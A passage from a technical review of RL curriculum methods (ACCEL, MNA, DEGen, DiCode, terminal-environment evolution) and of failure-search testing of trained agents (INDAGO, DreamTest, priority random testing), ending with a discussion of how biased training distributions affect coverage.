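Parker-Holder and colleagues say in one place that ACCEL used less than 0.05% of POET's training steps and in another that it used less than 0.5%. The second figure is correct. POET ran for up to 25,200 iterations on up to 20 terrains, with 512 episodes per terrain and at most 2,000 steps per episode, for a maximum of 516 billion steps. ACCEL used 2.07 billion, or 0.4% of that maximum. POET also used steps to test agents on other terrains, but even if every agent in every test also made a full training update, the total would stay below 900 billion, and the 0.05% figure would require more than 4 trillion.

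POET trains specialists, each on one terrain with a fixed arrangement of obstacles, while ACCEL trains one agent for all terrains. ACCEL's agents succeeded in about 3% of attempts on six of POET's hardest settings, with the obstacles rearranged for each attempt. POET's specialists had solved these settings with fixed obstacles, but nobody knows how they would do if the obstacles were rearranged.

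### A score for disappointments

Mead and colleagues wanted to find levels where the agent needs the key, so they first changed the score. Positive value loss rewards levels where the agent does better than it predicted. Their alternative, maximised negative advantage (MNA), rewards levels where the agent's prospects look good at some point and then get worse.

Let R(t, k) be the reward that the agent collects in the k steps after time t, plus the return it predicts from the state it has then reached, both discounted back to time t. The score over n steps is

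G(t, n) = max R(t, k) − R(t, n), with k from 0 to n

MNA averages this over all times t in the episode and over different values of n, giving less weight to larger values. For example, an agent might predict a return of 0.7 at the start and 0.9 when it sees the goal behind a wall, then fail to get past the door and end with a return of 0. Without discounting, G for the whole episode is 0.9 − 0 = 0.9.

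The formula is connected to regret because its maximum is a lower bound on the best achievable return, provided the level is deterministic and the agent's predictions are right. Under those conditions, a better policy could follow the same route to the most promising point and continue from there. Overestimates can still give unsolvable levels high scores, so Mead and colleagues give a score of zero to any level the agent has never solved.

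The table applies MNA to levels A to D, again with a single prediction v at the start. A success scores 0 and a failure scores v, so the expected score is (1 − p)v, where p is the success rate.

| Level | Regret | Positive value loss | MNA | MNA, accurate predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: unlearned trick | 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.16 |
| B: coin flip | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| C: unsolvable | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
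| D: expected failure | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

MNA corrects the main fault of positive value loss, which is that it nearly ignores A while the agent is overconfident. Once the agent's predictions are accurate, MNA is no better than positive value loss, because both scores equal p(1 − p). The rule that excludes C also excludes D, because a maze that needs the key scores zero until the agent has happened to pick up the key, open the door and reach the goal at least once.

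### Building the level while the agent explores

Mead and colleagues also replaced mutation with a generator called DEGen. Like the generator in PAIRED, it is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, but it builds the maze as the agent moves through it rather than all in advance. The agent sees only the five-by-five patch in front of it. Whenever new cells come into view, the generator fills each one with floor, wall, the goal, the key or the door before the agent takes its next step.

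A conventional generator places dozens of blocks and receives one score at the end, so it has trouble learning which blocks mattered. For each placement, DEGen receives the score for the steps up to the next one. It also skips cells that the agent never sees. It can learn to put a door in the agent's way without relying on a random edit to close the last gap.

The researchers tested agents on eight hand-designed mazes that all need the key, with eight training runs per method. The table gives the percentage solved by agents trained on grids of different sizes. All three methods used MNA.

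| Method | 13 cells | 17 cells | 21 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritised level replay | 84 | 77 | 43 |
| ACCEL | 90 | 57 | 31 |
| DEGen | 93 | 78 | 80 |

According to the paper, DEGen substantially outperforms the other methods on larger grids. Its lead is large at 21 cells, but at 17 cells it only ties with level replay. On 13-cell mazes without a key, the methods were close, at 92%, 91% and 96% in the order of the table. A generator that built each maze in advance reached only 34% there.

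On the smallest grid with a key, the choice of score mattered more than the choice of generator. Agents trained with level replay solved 3% of the test mazes when levels were scored by positive value loss and 29% when they were scored by maximum Monte Carlo. Domain randomisation, which doesn't select levels, led to 52%. Selecting by those two scores did worse probably because the agent did best on mazes where it could ignore the key. With MNA as the score, level replay reached 84%, compared with 68% for sampling for learnability.

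ACCEL's edits can hurt when the smoothness condition fails. They helped on 13-cell grids, where levels that need the key are less rare, but hurt on larger grids. This is likely because editing a maze that doesn't need the key mostly produces more mazes that don't need it, while random sampling keeps drawing from the whole level space.

In Sokoban, a puzzle where the agent pushes boxes onto targets, one possible edit adds or removes a box together with its target, which changes the difficulty gradually. With maximum Monte Carlo as the score, ACCEL solved 51% of 20 test puzzles, the best result of any method. Level replay solved 36%, and DEGen, using MNA, solved 49%. But gradual edits were not enough when ACCEL used MNA. It then solved only 21%, compared with 36% for level replay with the same score. Mead and colleagues suggest that MNA is less suitable when most solvable random levels are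 already difficult.

DEGen is also slow. A training run on mazes took almost 26 hours, compared with about 7 for level replay and 6 for ACCEL. The researchers compared the methods after the same number of agent updates, so level replay could have made nearly four times as many updates in the time DEGen took. They consider DEGen worthwhile for large grids, though they don't report whether longer training would close the gap at 21 cells. The simulator must also compute which parts of the level the agent can see, which is simple in a grid but much harder in a three-dimensional game or for a real robot.

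### Levels that language models write

A language model can make changes that random edits almost never would. Asked for a maze that needs a key, it can build a wall with a single opening and put the door there on the first attempt. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (Mitsides, Faldor and Cully, 2026) criticises earlier methods for assuming that levels form a smooth space with few parameters. In its method, DiCode, a language model writes levels for the survival game Craftax as Python programs, which can change the map, the agent's equipment, the rules of combat and the goal.

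DiCode still has the structure of an evolutionary algorithm. It keeps an archive of levels with the agent's success rate on each, and then repeats four steps:

1. It picks a parent that the agent solves at least half the time, but none of whose offspring the agent solves as much as a quarter of the time. Among these, it favours parents with high learnability.
2. The language model receives a description of the parent, along with the agent's results on that level and in the full game, and describes a new level.
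3. The model writes the code for it.
4. A short trial run removes programs that crash.

The choice of parents addresses the second condition. If the agent can solve a level but none of its offspring, the curriculum has a gap, and DiCode requests another level to bridge it. The agent spends 20% of its training in the full game, so the curriculum can't drift away from that game completely.

Unlike simple mazes, Craftax rewards many small achievements, such as eating, and agents collected these rewards instead of pursuing the level's goal. So a low success rate could mean either that the level was too hard or that the agent was ignoring its goal. Mitsides and colleagues therefore added a bonus for reaching the goal, worth at least twice the agent's usual return in the full game.

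DiCode achieved an average return 17% higher than the best earlier method. Its agents sometimes won late-game fights that agents trained with earlier methods never won. The curriculum also improved with the language model's reasoning ability. So the approach still needs a good search, but the model that proposes the edits now does part of that work.

### Environments built from observed weaknesses

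DiCode's language model relies on the agent's results. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) take a similar approach to training language-model agents in *GenEnv*, with a simulator that keeps generating tasks matched to the agent's current ability. In *Environment Evolution for Terminal Agents* (September 2026), Fan, Yu and colleagues at Tencent argue that this approach is inherently limited, because a generator that builds environments from observed failures will miss failures in situations the agent never reaches.

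For these command-line agents, an environment consists of an instruction, a computer set up for the task, and tests that check the result. Fan and colleagues describe a solution as a series of situations, σ, each with a skill, κ, that the agent must apply there. For a solution with L steps, the difficulty is

D = Σ [−log p(σₜ₋₁) − log p(κₜ | σₜ₋₁)], with t from 1 to L

A task is therefore harder if it has more steps, rarer situations, or skills that are less common in those situations. With base-2 logarithms, a situation with a probability of 1/8 and a skill with a probability of 1/4 add 3 + 2 = 5 to the difficulty.

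Difficulty can be calculated with probabilities from the model in training or from a reference distribution that represents general knowledge. Fan and colleagues define the model's weakness as the first difficulty minus the second. If a skill has a probability of 1/64 for the model but 1/4 in the reference distribution, the two difficulties are 6 and 2, and the weakness is 4. They argue that co-evolution, where environments adapt to the agent, mainly targets the skill term, and only in situations that the agent reaches from the initial environments. It does not systematically make tasks longer or introduce new situations. For example, an agent that never gets as far as restoring a database from a backup produces no failed attempts at that step.

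That last point is convincing, but the derivation doesn't prove that co-evolution must have this limit. A language model could respond to an observed failure with a longer task or an unfamiliar setting. The reference distribution also has blind spots. Fan and colleagues propose that an agent estimate it by searching the web, so the estimate would miss whatever that agent overlooks.

### Evolution without the agent's results

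Fan and colleagues instead evolve environments before training, without running the agent on them. In each generation, a group of language-model agents extracts the steps of the expected solution and changes them by adding steps, replacing a situation or replacing a skill. The group then rewrites the environment to match. A new environment must pass three checks: a reference solution succeeds, an empty solution fails, and a review finds no quality problems. The first check confirms that a terminal task can be solved, as a solver does for a maze.

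The researchers collected 47,678 existing environments, but only 127 met their standards for quality and difficulty. They added new ones to reach 500 and evolved each for up to 15 generations. The table shows the average effect of one generation on Claude Opus 5's success rate, in percentage points, when only one kind of change was allowed.

| Change | First generation | Average over 15 generations | Extra turns per generation (15-generation average) |
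|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a situation | −4.7 | −2.9 | 9.5 |
| Replace a skill | −4.0 | −2.7 | 10.6 |
| Add steps | −7.1 | −4.8 | 7.4 |

These figures come close to a direct measurement of smoothness. Each generation rewrote at least 85% of the instruction on average, yet the success rate fell by only a few points. Large edits to the text can therefore have small effects on difficulty, which is what selection needs. However, the average drop of 4.8 points looks wrong. Fifteen such drops add up to 72 points, but the success rate could fall by at most 50, because the researchers had admitted only environments that Claude Opus 5 solved at most half the time. Lineages that ended early may have distorted the average.

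When each generation could change only one situation and its skill, the success rate went up and down without reaching zero, perhaps because later edits partly undid earlier ones. With larger edits, the success rate fell steadily to zero for Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Tencent's Hy4 preview, even though nobody had designed the environments around any one model's failures.

For the training comparison, Fan and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 build the same number of environments for each method. They trained two Qwen3.6 models for 200 steps and tested them every ten steps on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks not used in training. The ensemble method builds larger tasks by merging ones that the agent has failed. Co-evolution reanalysed the agent's failures every 50 steps.

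| Method | Best score, 27-billion model (%) | Best score, 35-billion model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 60.0 | 52.8 |
| Co-evolution | 62.9 | 55.1 |
| Environment evolution | 71.5 | 64.9 |

Environment evolution improved the two models by 14.4 and 18.0 points, while co-evolution improved them by 5.8 and 8.2 from the same starting scores. Blind spots may not be the cause of this large difference, because the evolved environments are also arranged in series from easier to harder, and training moves to the next environment only after the agent succeeds in more than six of eight attempts. This schedule depends on the agent's results, even though the content of the environments doesn't. A more direct test would compare the methods on tasks with situations that never came up in the agent's earlier attempts.

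Some evidence also favours targeting observed weaknesses. *EnvHarness* (2026) describes a system that diagnoses an agent's flaws from its attempts and modifies existing environments to expose them. It can change the starting state or the interface, or combine tasks, and it keeps revising until new attempts confirm that the change works. On five benchmarks in four domains, this improved results on held-out tasks by up to 9.0 points and reduced the number of steps by 9.8%. Performance kept rising where training on human-built and generated environments had levelled off. DiCode also uses the agent's results, and its agents acquired skills they had previously lacked entirely. DiCode's language model could draw on a description of the game as well as on the agent's failures, so it could propose situations the agent had not yet reached.

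This suggests that the generator's knowledge matters at least as much as whether it uses the agent's results. Fan and colleagues used a stronger model to build environments for two weaker ones, and they plan to report experiments in which the same model builds the environments and learns from them. Such a model would have trouble generating situations outside its knowledge, even if it used its own failures as feedback.

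## Searching for failures in a trained agent

The searches described so far supply training data, so the agent keeps changing while they run. A developer can also freeze the agent's weights after training and search for levels where it fails, as a test before deployment. This search is simpler because failures found early remain failures, and a surrogate doesn't go out of date after every round of training, as the loss network in the tower-defence experiment did.

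A tester also wants to find levels like D, which the agent always fails, even though they would be useless for training. The fitness can therefore be the agent's chance of failure. The level still has to be solvable, and it should belong to the target distribution, because a failure on a level that never comes up may not matter.

### From failures to a failure rate

One failure on a solvable level proves that the agent has a weakness, but it doesn't show how often the agent will fail in use. If a search produces 50 levels and the agent fails on 40, the agent's failure rate on ordinary levels could still be one in a million, because the search selected those 50 for their difficulty.

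Let P(x) be the probability of level x in the target distribution and f(x) the chance that the agent fails on it. The failure rate is

p = Σ P(x) f(x)

With random testing, the share of failed tests estimates p directly. A tester who draws levels from a different distribution Q, which favours difficult ones, can correct for this with importance weights:

p̂ = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ)cᵢ, where w(x) = P(x)/Q(x)

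Here n is the number of tests, and cᵢ is 1 if the agent fails test i and 0 otherwise. If Q draws a level 500 times as often as P does, a failure there counts as 1/500 of a failure. The estimate averages to p over many repetitions, as long as Q gives some probability to every level where the agent might fail.

Suppose one level in 1,000 is of a special kind on which the agent fails half the time, and the agent fails on one in 10,000 of the others. The true failure rate is about 0.06%. A tester who runs 1,000 random levels has a 55% chance of finding no failures. If half of the 1,000 levels are special instead, the tester will find about 250 failures. Each special level has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so these failures contribute 250 × 0.002/1,000, or 0.05%, to the estimated failure rate.

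The remaining 0.01% comes from the ordinary levels, where the method is less reliable. Their weight is about 2, and a sample of 500 will usually contain no failure, so most runs give an estimate of about 0.05%. About one run in 20 includes an ordinary failure, which raises the estimate to 0.25%. The estimate is right on average, but most runs come out slightly low. The estimate is much less reliable if Q almost never produces a kind of level on which the agent fails. A common safeguard is to draw a fixed share of the tests from P. If that share is 10%, no weight can exceed 10.

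The variance is lowest when Q is proportional to P(x)√f(x). Nobody knows f(x) in advance, so a surrogate has to estimate it. An inaccurate surrogate makes the final estimate noisier but doesn't bias it.

An evolutionary search can't use this correction directly because Q(x), the chance that it produces a particular level, depends on every earlier generation and is unknown. A tester who wants a failure rate as well as a list of failures can train a surrogate on the search's results and use it to choose Q for a separate round of sampling. This rate measures how often the agent fails, not how badly it does on its worst levels, which Rutherford and colleagues measure with conditional value at risk.

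### Early searches

In *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*, Ruderman, Everett and colleagues tested agents that navigate three-dimensional mazes from a first-person view. Such agents had recently matched human performance on average on random mazes. The researchers optimised the wall layout to make the agents fail, and found surprisingly simple mazes in which the agents never reached the goal.

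The failures also transferred to other agents, including some with very different architectures, so they are unlikely to come from a quirk in one network's weights. The agents probably shared a gap in their training distribution, and random test mazes would have the same gap. Because failures transfer, a maze that one agent fails is also a quick first test for the next.

In *Optimising Worlds to Evaluate and Influence Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Everett, Cobb and colleagues (2019) report a racing-game experiment in which training on such levels helped. They trained a generative network to compress racetracks into short lists of numbers, then searched among those lists with an evolution strategy or Bayesian optimisation. The agent earned a reward of 0.99 on the best track, a plain loop, and 0.13 on the worst, which had many sharp corners and made it crash consistently.

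New agents were then trained only on tracks where a crash was more likely than not, and the crash rate fell from 0.11 to 0.04. The reward also fell by 5% because the new agents drove more slowly, so part of the improvement may come from general caution rather than skill at sharp corners.

The agents in these experiments failed often enough for a search to get started. In 2018, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind worked on a harder case, in which failures are so rare that there is almost nothing to guide a search. They trained a failure predictor on episodes from earlier, weaker versions of the same agent, which had failed much more often. They then used its predictions to choose which levels to run with the final agent.

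In a driving task, the median number of episodes before the first failure fell from 1,000 with random testing to 5. For a simulated humanoid, it fell from about 110,000 to 33. A median of 110,000 corresponds to a failure rate of about one in 160,000, so a developer could easily have run 10,000 random tests and concluded that the humanoid never fell. DeepMind's *robust and verified ai*, a blog post about this research, reports that the time needed fell from days to minutes. Uesato's team used importance weights to estimate the failure rate without bias.

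The method assumes that old and new versions of the agent fail in related ways. This is plausible when training gradually shrinks the set of levels where the agent fails, but less so when a bad habit appears late. For example, if late in training an agent begins to follow the left-hand wall, it may start to fail in mazes where the goal stands apart from the outer walls, and the older records would not show these failures.

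### Evolving tests with a surrogate

INDAGO, a testing tool by Matteo Biagiola and Paolo Tonella, combined this idea with evolutionary search. It works as follows:

1. During training, it records each level and whether the agent passed or failed.
2. It trains a small neural network on these records to predict the probability of failure from the level's settings.
3. A genetic algorithm starts from levels that the agent failed in training, and evolves them towards a higher predicted probability. A hill climber, which improves one level at a time, can take its place.
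4. The tester runs the resulting levels with the trained agent to see which ones really cause a failure.

Only the last step uses the simulator. The search's weakness is that its fitness function rewards only failure, so it can return many versions of the same failure. For example, a parking agent that hits the car to the left of its space will probably do so from many slightly different starting positions.

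Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2025), in *The Pursuit of Diversity*, therefore added a second objective. Their algorithm, INDAGO-Nexus, keeps an archive of the levels it has selected and also rewards new levels for being far from them. The two objectives often conflict, so it looks for levels on the Pareto front, where neither objective can improve without worsening the other. When progress stalls, it archives one level from the front and starts again. This can be the level with the highest predicted probability of failure or the one at the "knee", which offers the best compromise.

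They compared the two tools on a humanoid robot, a self-driving car and an agent that parks a car, with 50 runs each. To count distinct failures, they grouped the agent's trajectories by similarity and counted the groups. The table gives medians.

| Benchmark | Distinct failures, INDAGO | Distinct failures, INDAGO-Nexus | All failures, INDAGO | All failures, INDAGO-Nexus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 5 | 7 | 14.5 | 10 |
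| Humanoid | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

INDAGO-Nexus raised the median number of distinct failures for the self-driving car from 3 to 5.5. It also took 18% to 67% less time to find its first failure. In parking, it found fewer failures in total but more kinds, which is more useful to a developer who wants to know what to fix. INDAGO's failing parking levels were so alike that in the median run they all fell into one group.

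For the self-driving car, choosing the level with the highest predicted probability of failure led to 6 distinct failures, compared with 5 or 5.5 for the knee. These results don't support Bartlett and colleagues' claim that the knee consistently gave more diverse failures. Every candidate on the front had already evolved under both objectives, so the final choice may not need to favour diversity again.

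### Imagining the episode

INDAGO's surrogate takes a level's settings and predicts whether the agent will fail, without modelling what happens during the run. For a driving agent, it predicts from a description of the road whether the car will leave it. *DREAMTEST* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces this surrogate with a world model, a network that learns how an environment changes in response to actions.

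The training log contains the observations, actions and rewards of every step, and INDAGO uses none of them. DreamTest trains on all of them. To score a new level, it does the following:

1. It converts the level's settings into an initial internal state.
2. It predicts the agent's next action and the state that follows. The settings stay available at every step, so the model still has the shape of a bend when the imagined car reaches it.
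3. After each step, it predicts the probability that the episode ends there, and the probability that such an ending would be a failure.
4. It repeats this for several imagined episodes, because the predicted states are partly random, and averages the scores.

The score of one imagined episode is

s = Σ eₜyₜ

where eₜ is the probability that the episode ends at step t and yₜ is the predicted probability of failure at that step. For example, an imagined car might have a 10% chance of stopping at the first step, 45% at the second and 45% at the third, with failure predictions of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2. The score is then 0.09 + 0.36 + 0.09 = 0.54. DreamTest sees a disproportionate number of failures in training, so 0.54 is not a true probability. Xu and colleagues use the scores only to rank levels.

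They tested DreamTest on the same three tasks, which they call Parking, Humanoid and DonkeyCar. A Parking level specifies the target space, the occupied spaces and the car's starting position. A Humanoid level is a slightly disturbed starting posture, described by 47 values. A DonkeyCar level is a track made of twelve segments.

The imagined episodes are only roughly accurate. In DonkeyCar, the imagined car sometimes drives past the point where the real one crashes. For ranking, the episodes only need to be accurate enough that dangerous levels score higher than safe ones. Xu and colleagues measured the ranking by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and equals the failure rate for a random one. In DonkeyCar, where the failure rate was 0.13, DreamTest scored 0.42 and the best older surrogate scored 0.30. In Parking, where the failure rate was 0.014,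 they scored 0.12 and 0.06, so even the better ranking was far from perfect.

They also tested the same trained model without imagined episodes, by attaching a simple classifier to its representation of the level. In DonkeyCar, the score dropped from 0.39 to 0.18 on the labels in the training log. In Humanoid, it hardly changed, from 0.21 to 0.205. A humanoid's starting posture largely determines whether it falls, while a car can drive well for a long time before it reaches a bend where it fails.

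### Outdated labels and repeated failures

Earlier evaluations treated the pass or fail in the training log as ground truth, but the log records what the agent did at that point in training, and the agent kept learning. Xu and colleagues reran most of the logged levels with the final agent. Only 2% of the labels in Parking changed, but failures were so rare that 71 of the roughly 118 recorded failures were passes on the rerun.

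These reruns also allow a rough check of Uesato's assumption. The percentages below follow from the published counts.

| Benchmark | Recorded failures that fail again | Recorded passes that now fail |
|---|---|---|
| Parking | 40% | 0.5% |
| Humanoid | 41% | 4% |
| DonkeyCar | 62% | 6% |

In Humanoid and DonkeyCar, the final agent was about ten times as likely to fail levels it had failed during training as it was to fail other levels. In Parking, it was almost 90 times as likely. Past failures are therefore a good guide to new ones, but they miss some because passes far outnumber failures in the log. In Humanoid, the agent had passed more than half of the levels it later failed.

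Not all of these changes come from learning. In Humanoid, 439 failures became passes and 406 passes became failures, which looks more like chance than steady improvement. The final agent attempted each level only once, so some of the new labels may also be wrong.

The other problem was that the count of failures could include some already in the training log. INDAGO's searches start from these recorded failures and can return one unchanged. INDAGO-Nexus can too, because it rewards distance from the tests it has already selected, not from the training log. Xu and colleagues counted a failure as novel only if its settings, rounded to four decimal places, differed from those of every recorded failure.

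In DonkeyCar, the genetic algorithm with DreamTest as its surrogate produced an average of 36.8 failures in 50 tests, but 33.0 of them were exact copies of failures in the log. Even a novel failure can be a trivial variation on an old one, so the researchers also grouped the failures by the car's path. The genetic algorithm's novel failures covered 1.1 groups per run.

### Which search finds the most

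Every method proposed 50 levels per run, which the researchers then ran in the simulator. They combined each surrogate with three kinds of search. Ranking generates 3,000 random levels and picks the 50 with the highest scores, without evolving them. The genetic algorithm and the hill climber start from recorded failures. In the table, each surrogate is an average of ten separately trained models, and the numbers are novel failures averaged over ten runs.

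| Surrogate and search | Parking | Humanoid | DonkeyCar |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamTest, ranking | 6.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| DreamTest, genetic algorithm | 10.1 | 21.4 | 3.8 |
| DreamTest, hill climbing | 14.5 | 19.9 | 4.7 |
| Best result with any other surrogate | 11.2 | 17.6 | 6.8 |

DreamTest's best combination found 29% more novel failures than the best competitor in Parking, 22% more in Humanoid and 79% more in DonkeyCar. The difference in Humanoid was not statistically significant. Random testing found fewer than one failure per run in Parking and DonkeyCar, and at most four in Humanoid.

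Part of the improvement comes from averaging ten models. A single DreamTest model found at most 10.2 novel failures in Parking and 12.7 in Humanoid, fewer than the best averages of simpler surrogates. Averaging also helped INDAGO's classifier, raising its result with the genetic algorithm in Parking from 5.4 to 11.2. This takes little compute, since one classifier trains in less than ten minutes. A DreamTest model takes about 20 minutes, or an hour for DonkeyCar. Xu and colleagues could run INDAGO-Nexus only on Parking, where it found 5.7 novel failures with a single classifier, so its second objective, which was designed for variety, added little to the count.

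The choice of search mattered as much as the choice of surrogate, and evolution wasn't always better. In DonkeyCar, ranking found three times as many novel failures as the genetic algorithm and covered 4.8 groups instead of 1.1. Xu and colleagues suggest that DreamTest was too accurate for the genetic algorithm. It gave high scores to the area around a known failure, so the search stayed there. Less accurate surrogates let the search move away, and some of them found more failures. Other remedies would be to start the genetic algorithm from random levels or to lower the fitness of levels close to the log.

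In Parking, both searches that start from known failures beat DreamTest's ranking, because looking near a known failure is easier than picking failures out of a random pool. At a failure rate of 1.4%, a pool of 3,000 random levels contains about 42 failures, and the ranking isn't accurate enough to put most of them in the top 50.

Xu and colleagues did not retrain the agents on the failures they found, so it is unknown whether more varied failures would also make better training data.

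### Starting at the boundary

In *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) search for failures without a surrogate or evolution. They argue that a person who knows the task can usually tell which levels are hardest. For example, a pole is harder to balance if it starts tilted and moving, so the hardest levels are at the limits of the allowed settings. Their method, priority random testing (PRT), tests those levels first and then spreads its tests over the rest of the level space.

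For a single setting between 0 and 1, PRT places each new test as far as possible from the earlier ones. If it has tested 0.3 and 0.8, the midpoint 0.55 is 0.25 away from the nearest test, but 0 is 0.3 away, so it tests near 0 next. PRT tests near the limits early because a test there has a neighbour on only one side.

Finding the emptiest spot is hard when there are many settings, so PRT chooses their values one at a time. It finds the setting with the widest gap between tested values and picks a value in that gap. It then keeps only the earlier tests with similar values of that setting and repeats this for the remaining settings until each has a value. If the hardest levels lie in the middle of the settings' ranges, a simple transformation swaps the middle and the limits.

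Lin and colleagues tested agents that failed between 56 and 226 times in 100,000 random levels. In Cart Pole the agent balances a pole on a cart, in Lunar Lander it lands a spacecraft, and in Mountain Car it rocks a car back and forth to get out of a valley. They also checked that the hardest levels were solvable. The table shows the average number of tests before the first failure, over 20 runs. MAP-Elites is an evolutionary algorithm that keeps good candidates for many different kinds of behaviour, and MDPFuzz mutates earlier tests, selecting those with low reward more often.

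| Method | Cart Pole | Lunar Lander | Mountain Car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRT | 63 | 70 | 444 | 525 |
| Random testing | 492 | 533 | 2,177 | 1,261 |
| MAP-Elites | 1,617 | 567 | 656 | 1,789 |
| MDPFuzz | 2,341 | 616 | 96 | 1,268 |

PRT needed 58% to 87% fewer tests than random testing, while MAP-Elites did worse than random testing on three of the four tasks. PRT's advantage over MAP-Elites in Humanoid was not statistically significant.

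The rewards explain much of this. In Cart Pole, every level that the agent passes earns exactly 500, so reward can't guide a search from levels the agent passes easily towards levels it barely passes. The maze with the locked door has the same problem. In Lunar Lander, some levels that the agent passes have low rewards and lead the search away from the failures. In Mountain Car, low-reward levels surround the failures, and both MAP-Elites and MDPFuzz easily beat random testing.

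MDPFuzz's figure of 96 for Mountain Car, though, appears to leave out the tests that must be run before the method can start. Lin and colleagues supplied it with 2,000 random levels that the agent had passed. At Mountain Car's failure rate, 2,000 random tests have about a 67% chance of including a failure, so a tester would often have found one before MDPFuzz began.

Counting only the first failure also puts evolution at a disadvantage. Once MAP-Elites finds a failure, it mutates it and finds many more nearby, but these don't count. However, MAP-Elites can miss whole regions of failures. In Cart Pole, it never found a group of failures near one edge of the level space, and Lin and colleagues report that more tests were unlikely to help.

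### When a test needs evolution

PRT works well when failures form large blocks where a person would expect them. Lin and colleagues found such blocks in agents from eight training algorithms, but they also found isolated failures elsewhere, which PRT finds only by spreading its tests evenly. Spreading tests evenly soon becomes infeasible as the number of settings grows. Humanoid has 47 settings, and testing every combination of just their highest and lowest values would take 2⁴⁷ tests, about 140 trillion.

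The approach also depends on a person's judgement of what is difficult. In Mountain Car, the researchers expected failures where the car starts at rest at the bottom of the valley, but most occurred a little to the right. That error was small enough for PRT to remain useful. Ruderman and colleagues' agents got lost in simple mazes. A tester who began with the levels they thought were hardest would reach these last. Mazes also have no range of values with limits to test, because each cell is either wall or floor.

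Lin and colleagues did not include INDAGO or DreamTest in their comparison, so their results are evidence against evolution guided by reward, but not against evolution guided by a surrogate trained on past failures. Such a surrogate can tell apart two Cart Pole levels with the same reward if the agent used to fail on one of them.

A good surrogate also makes evolution less necessary, since ranking random levels may be enough. Scoring a level with the average of ten DreamTest models takes about 10 milliseconds. At that rate, a failure as rare as one in 160,000, like those of Uesato's humanoid, would appear about once in 27 minutes, and a one-in-a-billion failure about once in 116 days. Evolution could shorten the search if the predicted probability of failure rises gradually towards the failing level, but a surrogate can only predict that rise if its training log contains similar failures.

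## What evolved training levels do to coverage

Developers who breed training levels usually want to improve the agent's coverage of the target distribution. "Coverage" can mean four different things:

- Support: which levels the generator can produce at all.
- Frequency: how often each kind of level comes up in training.
- Variety: how many distinct failure behaviours the search finds.
- Success: on what share of the target distribution the agent succeeds.

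The simulator limits which situations evolved levels can cover. In *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration*, Jiang and colleagues point out that a simulator with a fixed set of parameters can offer only the experiences its designers built it to simulate. For example, if the simulator has no ice, no search will produce an icy road.

Within that limit, a generator can raise one kind of coverage and lower another. Suppose an agent solves every maze except the one in 1,000 that needs a detour round a long wall. A generator then puts long walls in half the training mazes, and the agent learns the detour. If its success rate on ordinary mazes falls to 97% because it practises them less, its overall success rate falls from 99.9% to 97%. The variety of failures found can also change separately from their number. INDAGO-Nexus, for example, found fewer parking failures than INDAGO but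 more kinds of them.

### When biased sampling is harmless

Changing how often each kind of level appears does not always change what the agent should learn. If a sign at the start of each maze shows whether the goal is on the left or the right, the best policy is to follow the sign, however often each side comes up.

Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, give the general argument. Let τ be the agent's history, meaning everything it has observed and done so far in the episode. The value of a policy π after that history is an average over the levels θ that the agent might be in:

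V(π | τ) = Σ P(θ | τ) V(π | τ, θ)

If the history fits only one level, P(θ | τ) is 1 for that level and 0 for all others, whatever the training frequencies. The best policy is then the same for every training distribution that includes the level. So biased sampling is harmless if the agent can tell which level it is in and the generator gives every target level some probability.

The argument applies to the best possible policy, which a real network may not reach. A network too small to handle every level well will do better on the levels that come up most often, at the expense of rarer ones. Training time is also limited, so the agent will hardly learn anything from a level that comes up once in a million episodes, even though that level satisfies the condition on support.

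### A goal the agent cannot see

Now remove the sign, and suppose the goal is on the left in 90% of the target levels. The agent can try only one side, and finding the goal is worth 1. If a generator puts the goal on the right in 60% of the training levels, the possible policies earn the following:

| Policy | Average return in training | Average return on the target distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Always left | 0.4 | 0.9 |
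| Always right | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Coin flip | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The agent learns to go right, which is the best policy in training but the worst on the target distribution. Going left remains the best policy in training as long as more than half of the training levels have the goal on the left, so the generator could make each right-hand level up to nine times as likely as before, relative to the left-hand ones, without doing harm. Beyond that point, the return on the target distribution drops abruptly from 0.9 to 0.1.

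A search for high loss pushes training towards that point. An agent that always goes left and correctly predicts a return of 0.9 has a squared error of 0.01 when the goal is on the left and 0.81 when it is on the right. Regret is also higher on the right-hand levels, at 1 compared with 0 on the left. The minimax regret policy is the coin flip, which gives up 0.4 of expected return on the target distribution to protect against the worst case. That may be worth it if the developer doesn't trust the 90% figure, but not if the figure is reliable.

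Jiang and colleagues built a harder version of this problem. The agent passes through up to eight rooms, kicking open a locked door to leave each one, and then eats either an apple or a banana. Only one is correct, and nothing in the level shows which. The apple is correct in 70% of levels. The reward for a correct choice is 3 for the apple and 10 for the banana, so always eating the apple gives an average reward of 2.1, and always eating the banana gives 3. The apple would be the better choice if it were correct in more than 10/13 of levels (about 77%), so a small shift in the training levels can reverse the best policy.

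Agents trained for 200 million steps, with ten runs per method. Domain randomisation kept the true odds of each fruit being correct, but its agents rarely got through all the rooms, and their average return levelled off at about 1. Prioritised level replay did worse because its curriculum kept changing which fruit was usually correct. The best method let the curriculum choose the rooms but always drew the correct fruit at the true odds. Its agents learned to choose the banana whenever they completed a level.

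### Correcting the odds

Drawing the hidden parameters at their true odds works for the fruit because the correct choice affects only the final reward. It works less well when the agent needs practice with the rare case. In Jiang and colleagues' example, a car races on a track with black ice, which the driver can't see and where the car can't accelerate or brake. In the target distribution, about 6% of track tiles are icy on average, and tracks with much more ice are rare, so the agent hardly ever practises on them unless the curriculum can add ice. But if the curriculum adds ice, the agent may learn to expect it everywhere and drive too slowly.

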